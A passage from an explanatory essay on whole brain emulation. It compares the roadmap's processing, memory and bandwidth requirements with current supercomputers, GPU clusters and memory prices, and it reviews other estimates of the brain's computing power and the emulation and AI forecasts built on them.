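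Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated a date for emulating a mouse brain. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so they subtracted 11 years from the human date on the supercomputer trend, which puts a level 5 mouse emulation in 2022. By the published figures, that emulation needs 10¹⁹ FLOPS. The fastest listed machine in November 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The corrected level 5 figure lowers the requirement to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, which LineShine exceeds.

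The TOP500 leaves out much of the world's computing power, because companies building AI systems rarely enter their clusters. Only 27 machines were new to the November 2026 list, the fewest ever. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the AI hardware in use worldwide has the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each H100 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the total is about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPS, more than the published requirement for one human brain at level 5.

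These operations are less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic that the TOP500 measures. Zanichelli and colleagues assumed 16-bit arithmetic when they estimated the processing an emulation needs, but nobody has shown that it is accurate enough for a faithful emulation. If 16-bit arithmetic is accurate enough, processing is already much cheaper. The table below assumes $30,000 per H100 and counts only the GPUs, except in the 64-bit row, which covers a whole supercomputer. The memory rows use the retail prices discussed below. Each row assumes that the full budget is spent on one kind of hardware.

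| Hardware | $1 million buys | $100 million buys | Level 4 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit processing | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS | 10¹⁸ FLOPS |
| 16-bit processing | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS | 10¹⁸ FLOPS |
| Memory, September 2025 | 370 terabytes | 37,000 terabytes | 8,000 terabytes |
| Memory, March 2026 | 86 terabytes | 8,600 terabytes | 8,000 terabytes |

Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated the role of GPUs in a footnote. People were then debating whether consumer graphics processors should count as costing about $0.20 per billion FLOPS, which would have made them nearly 500 times cheaper than Roadrunner. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an emulation might gain several orders of magnitude if it could run on such hardware. Researchers have since moved many brain simulations to GPUs, and a single GPU can now run a model of an entire insect nervous system. The hardware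 prediction was good, but large brain models use only a small part of modern machines' arithmetic capacity.

The price of a machine also excludes the cost of running it. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts. At the same efficiency, a machine running at 10¹⁸ FLOPS would draw 19 megawatts, which would cost about $17 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A $1 million emulator would need chips that are much more efficient as well as cheaper.

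### Memory prices

Level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, which would cost $1 million at 12.5 cents per gigabyte. The roadmap expected memory to reach that price in 2019. Bergal (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, used McCallum's price series to study DRAM, which computers use as working memory. From 1957 onwards, its price fell tenfold about every five years, as the roadmap had found. From 2010, however, it fell by only 15% a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall takes about 14 years. Applying the roadmap's trend up to 2010 and the slower rate afterwards gives a price of about $2 per gigabyte in 2019, some 16 times the price needed.

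Memory prices were still well above the target six years later. The blog post *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026) records a 32-gigabyte kit that cost $86 in September 2025, or $2.69 per gigabyte. By March 2026 the same kit cost $370, or $11.56 per gigabyte. If prices had kept falling at the post-2010 rate from their September 2025 level, they would have reached 12.5 cents per gigabyte in about 2044.

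Demand from AI data centres caused the jump. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments grew only about 4%. That implies average prices had risen about 4.5-fold. The market researcher TrendForce expected further increases into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected large markets to keep making hardware cheaper, but here a large market raised prices. It is unclear whether the increase will last, since memory prices have spiked and fallen before.

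High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory made of stacked chips placed beside the processor, costs even more. Manufacturers sell it under confidential contracts, so outsiders can only estimate its price. For HBM4, the newest generation, TrendForce's 2027 price range works out to $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, the memory for level 4 would cost $190 million to $350 million.

### Memory and communication as bottlenecks

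The roadmap treats processing as the more serious obstacle and predicts that a large computer will be able to hold the brain's connections in working memory fairly soon. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized simulations are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors. El Capitan has more than the published processing power for level 4, but its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory fall short of the 8 petabytes (8,000 terabytes) required. NEC's Earth Simulator, a leading machine of 2004, had 41 trillion FLOPS and 10 terabytes of memory. From the Earth Simulator to El Capitan, twenty years later, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold.

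Other large machines do have enough memory in total. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists 9.6 petabytes for Frontier and about 13 for LineShine, both above the two published requirements for level 4. But only about 1.5 petabytes of LineShine's memory is high-bandwidth memory, and the rest is slower.

The speed of memory matters as much as its size. A level 4 program that updates every synapse 1,000 times a second has to read 8 petabytes for each update, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second. LineShine's HBM can deliver about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second in total. Even if all the data fitted in HBM, the program would run more than 40 times slower than real time, although the machine has twice the processing power that the published estimate requires. An event-driven program would avoid most of these reads.

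Sandberg and Bostrom found that the time needed to fetch data from memory improved tenfold only every 18.9 years, and warned that an emulator might need many small processors, each with its own memory. Their dates, however, depend only on how much memory and arithmetic a dollar buys. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, tenfold improvements take about 4, 10 and 14 years, respectively.

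The tighter constraint depends on the emulation's level of detail. El Capitan has about half the memory that the roadmap gives for level 5, but less than 0.02% of the published processing power, or about 0.15% of the corrected figure. If an emulation needs thousands of compartments per neuron, processing remains the harder problem, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected. Memory and communication are the tighter constraints in models with simple neurons or only a few compartments per neuron.

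A human-scale simulation on LineShine shows how large the effect can be. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) modelled 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as Lu and colleagues had simulated in 2024. The program sustained 24.4 petaFLOPS, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the processors it used. That is close to LineShine's 22 petaFLOPS on HPCG, a benchmark limited mainly by how fast a machine can move data. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used 145,728 of the machine's processors and ran at an estimated 7.31 petaFLOPS, roughly 1.5% of their peak, according to Feng and colleagues.

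Much of the difficulty comes from the small size of the messages. In CerebroSim, the average message carrying spikes between processors was 357 bytes, whereas network links typically need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Feng and colleagues therefore grouped messages heading the same way. They also used the natural delay before a spike reaches its target to send data while the processors did other work. Together these changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version using standard communication software.

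They saved memory by regenerating synapses from random-number seeds, much as Izhikevich had in 2005. With either method, the regenerated synapses cannot store what a particular brain has learned. In a test on part of the model, regeneration and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

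## How do the figures compare with other estimates, and how did forecasters use them?

The published estimates of the brain's processing power that Sandberg and Bostrom collected in an appendix range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. The lowest was scaled up from the retina, and the highest assumes that protein filaments inside neurons also compute. Much of the spread arises because some writers estimated the computing power needed to do what people can do, while others estimated the power needed to reproduce the way the brain does it.

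Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs. Counting the bricks in an existing bridge shows how many are enough to cross the river, but not the minimum needed. Similarly, a working model of the brain would show that a certain amount of computing power is enough for human abilities, but a program built on other principles might need far less.

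The roadmap's emulation has to reproduce the brain's own mechanisms and keep one person's memories, so it can take fewer shortcuts than a system that only has to match human abilities. Its requirements should therefore be higher than estimates for such a system, and they are higher at level 4 and the more detailed levels.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Merkle

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, because scientists understand its job fairly well and robot vision programs do something similar. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each indicating an edge or some motion in one patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A vision program takes about 100 instructions for each detection:

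10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Sandberg and Bostrom classed this as a level 3 estimate, and it is a tenth of their own level 3 figure. It leaves each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons, much like the populations in a level 3 model. (The roadmap's appendix appears to credit him with 1,000 MIPS per neuron, a million times his actual figure.)

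The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina. Moravec scaled by volume. His chapter lists 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neuron count would have produced 10¹², a hundred times less. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled an earlier calculation that used neuron counts and came to 10¹³. The method also assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the retina, which is one reason Carlsmith gave it little weight. He also noted that some recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher numbers, but considered them even weaker evidence.

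In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. Cheap machines now have the raw speed he thought necessary. Carlsmith listed a 2020 price of about $10,000 for Nvidia's V100, a GPU that performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Moravec estimated memory at one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. The roadmap's level 4 figure is 80 times higher because it assumes ten times as many synapses and eight times as many bytes for each.

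The inventor Ray Kurzweil used simple multiplication in 1999:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶

Sandberg and Bostrom assigned this estimate to level 4. Their own level 4 figure, once corrected, is 500 times as high because they assumed ten times as many connections, five times as many updates per second, and ten operations per update instead of one.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives separate figures for matching a brain's abilities and for copying a person. He estimated the first by scaling up programs that already did the work of a brain region. Software for locating sounds needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second to do the work of at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which implies roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum implies 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be conservative.

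He thought that "uploading" a particular person might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He estimated about 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each to capture the complicated interactions within dendrites, which gives 10¹⁹ calculations per second. This happens to equal the corrected level 4 figure, although the roadmap doesn't include dendrites until level 5. His two memory estimates are even further apart, at 10¹³ bits (about 1.25 terabytes) for a person's knowledge and skills and 10¹⁸ bits (125,000 terabytes) for the brain's connections and their chemistry.

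Kurzweil expected that by around 2020, $1,000 would buy enough hardware to match human abilities, and that the software would follow about ten years later. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ operations per second in 2020, a thousandth of what he had estimated was needed. He had argued that a thousandfold error would delay his forecasts by only about eight years, because he expected hardware progress to keep accelerating. On the roadmap's commodity trend, the same error would mean a 19-year delay. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the requirement to 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same as Moravec's.

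Ralph Merkle, who later took part in the Oxford workshop, worked from the brain's energy supply. In an axon with an insulating sheath, a nerve impulse jumps between gaps about a millimetre apart. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, treated each stretch as a small capacitor that discharges and recharges as the impulse passes, and calculated that one jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain runs on about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful signalling:

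10 watts ÷ (5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in sequence, and the signal travels about 100 millimetres. He concluded that one jump corresponds to about one synapse operation. This is the weakest step, because it ignores the many synapses that a branching axon reaches at the same time. Merkle also multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶, and calculated 10¹² to 10¹⁴ from the retina. He settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

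The brain's energy budget limits how many signals it can send, but not how much arithmetic a computer needs to reproduce each signal's effect. If each signal takes ten operations, Merkle's figure becomes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, close to what an event-driven level 4 model would need. The energy argument hardly constrains estimates for a level 5 model, because that model keeps computing between signals.

### Carlsmith's estimate

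Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know when AI might match human abilities, so Carlsmith investigated for it how much computing power that would take. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith judged it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS is enough, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These are personal judgements, and they assume that someone has written the right software and that memory and communication are not bottlenecks.

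| Estimate | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle | Match the brain's raw signalling | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |
| Moravec | Match human behaviour | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Match the abilities of every brain region | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith | Match human performance on cognitive tasks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Copy a particular person | 10¹⁹ |
| Roadmap, level 4 | Emulate a particular brain with spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ (corrected: 10¹⁹) |
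| Roadmap, level 5 | Emulate a particular brain with detailed neurons | 10²² (corrected: 1.2 × 10²¹) |

The agreement in the top four rows is weaker evidence than it looks. Kurzweil argued that different methods supported each other by giving similar answers. But Carlsmith pointed out that many published estimates multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate and differ mainly in the numbers they use, so a flaw in that method would make all of them wrong. Carlsmith also thought that many of them assumed firing rates that were too high.

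Whether to expect a higher figure depends largely on where one places the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted started from simple neuron models that have had some success and asked for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others started from the neuron's full biophysical complexity and asked for evidence that a simpler model captures everything that matters. Neuroscientists can rarely show that a simpler model is sufficient, because they cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once and often do not know what task a circuit performs. Anyone who starts by assuming that all the detail matters is therefore unlikely to change their mind. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger overall.

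Physics provides another argument against very high figures. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 10²² erasures per second. Carlsmith did not consider the argument airtight, but thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more operations per second than this. The roadmap's level 6 figure is about 1,000 times higher. That figure could still be right, because a simulation can use many operations to model chemistry that happens in the brain without being computed. But the gap suggests that most of the operations would go into tracking molecules rather than reproducing the brain's own computation.

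The main reason to expect a higher requirement is that simple models have yet to reproduce even a simple animal. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists had mapped their connections by 1986. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its nervous system's biological behaviour. Larson thought planners should use the most conservative estimates until someone shows how much detail a model can leave out. Some published estimates that include computation within dendrites reach 10²¹. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, acknowledged that the choice of experts may have favoured low numbers.

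Larson's caution applies more strongly to emulation than to AI, because an emulation has to keep whatever biology makes one person different from another, including biology that an AI could ignore and still write good software. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ therefore gives little reason to lower the roadmap's figures for levels 4 and 5. However, Carlsmith noticed that the published level 4 figure doesn't follow from its inputs, and suspected strong selection effects in the workshop poll.

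### Forecasts of brain emulation

The roadmap gives separate dates for memory and processing, which are easy to confuse. In a draft chapter, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave 2019 and 2029 as the dates when there would be enough computing capacity for emulation. The roadmap gives 2029 for level 6, but only for memory. Its processing dates for that level are 2044 on the supercomputer trend and 2087 on the commodity trend, 15 and 58 years later. Readers of the draft pointed out the mistake.

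Sandberg tried to turn the roadmap's figures into a proper forecast in 2014 with a Monte Carlo model, which draws uncertain inputs at random many times over and looks at the spread of results. Each run draws:

- a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology (level 5), with a variance of one level
- a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely
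- a curve for the future price of computing, fitted to a random resample of historical data and levelling off eventually
- a starting date for serious research on scanning, within the next 30 years
- the time that scanning takes from that date, about ten years on average
- the time that neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years

In the simulation, emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Over 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. The chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

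These dates cover only the runs in which emulation arrived. In the other 20%, computing power levelled off before it reached the requirement. Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of hardware prices collected by Nordhaus. The median date moved earlier, to 2059, but the share of runs in which emulation never arrived rose to 51%. The median is earlier because this version has less computing power in the long run, so the demanding cases never succeed and those that remain tend to arrive early.

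When Sandberg replaced the levelling-off curve with steady exponential growth, the median date moved from 2064 to 2115, although he wrote that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". That shift is larger than the gap between the quartiles in any single version of the model. Steady growth can eventually meet any requirement, but it gave a later date here because the fitted curve followed the slow long-term trend and missed the faster progress after 2000.

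Sandberg may also have mixed up his units. He wrote that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it takes more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he equated roughly with the proteome level (level 7). But the roadmap's requirement for level 7 is 10²⁶ FLOPS, which is only about 10²⁰ MIPS. The 10²⁷ limit does seem to be in MIPS, because in the median scenario $1 million buys 7.7 × 10²⁶ MIPS in 2100. If the program compared the roadmap's FLOPS directly with MIPS, it overstated the computing power emulation needs by a factor of a million, so its hardware dates are too late and its failure rates too high. The error may equally be confined to the sentence equating the limit with level 7.

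The model leaves out memory because Sandberg expected enough storage to be available many years before enough processing power. Memory prices since then have undermined that assumption, at least for emulations with simple neurons. Sandberg described the model's results as largely a combination of his own guesses, to be taken "with a great deal of salt".

The model is more useful for showing why the order in which the technologies arrive matters. If hardware comes last, researchers will emulate small animals first and everyone will have years of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could arrive suddenly, when computers can already run huge numbers of emulations or run them very fast. Bostrom made a similar point about warning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the discussion notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. For the level of detail an emulation needs,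 the notes refer readers to the roadmap. They also cite the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate molecules.

In 2025, Jun Igarashi projected that simulating a whole mouse brain would be possible around 2034, and a human brain after 2044. The mouse date is 12 years later than the one implied by the roadmap's supercomputer trend for level 5. Both of Igarashi's dates are for simulations, not for emulations of a particular brain.

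### Brain estimates in forecasts of AI

Moravec and Kurzweil used their estimates to predict when AI would match people, assuming that software would follow once the hardware was cheap enough. At Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra was instead investigating when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system, and her colleague Carlsmith wrote that this work drew on his 2020 analysis of brain estimates. The roadmap probably influenced Cotra's forecast mostly indirectly, through Carlsmith, who cited it as one estimate among many and relied on lower figures.

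Training a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A forecast of human-level performance from trained systems therefore needs an estimate of how much training it would take, which can't be derived from the brain's processing power alone. An emulation wouldn't need this training, because the scanned brain has already learned.

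The gap between the two kinds of estimate also bears on whether emulation could arrive before AI that surpasses people. On the roadmap's commodity trend, $1 million would buy Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2023, 19 years before it would buy the published level 4 requirement and 45 years before level 5. In practice, a single H100 reaches Carlsmith's figure in 16-bit arithmetic. But each has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a level 4 emulation would take 100,000 of them, costing about $3 billion.

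Emulation could still come first if writing the software for AI turned out to be much harder than scanning and modelling a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had some reason to take that possibility seriously in 2008, when they wrote that AI, unlike emulation, offered no clear measure of how far away success was. That possibility now looks unlikely, because AI systems do a growing share of skilled work while no one has emulated even a worm. If AI does come first, forecasts extrapolated from past trends in scanning and neuroscience may put emulation too late, because AI could speed up both fields. Researchers would still have to prepare and image a physical brain, and use animals to check that the resulting models behave correctly.
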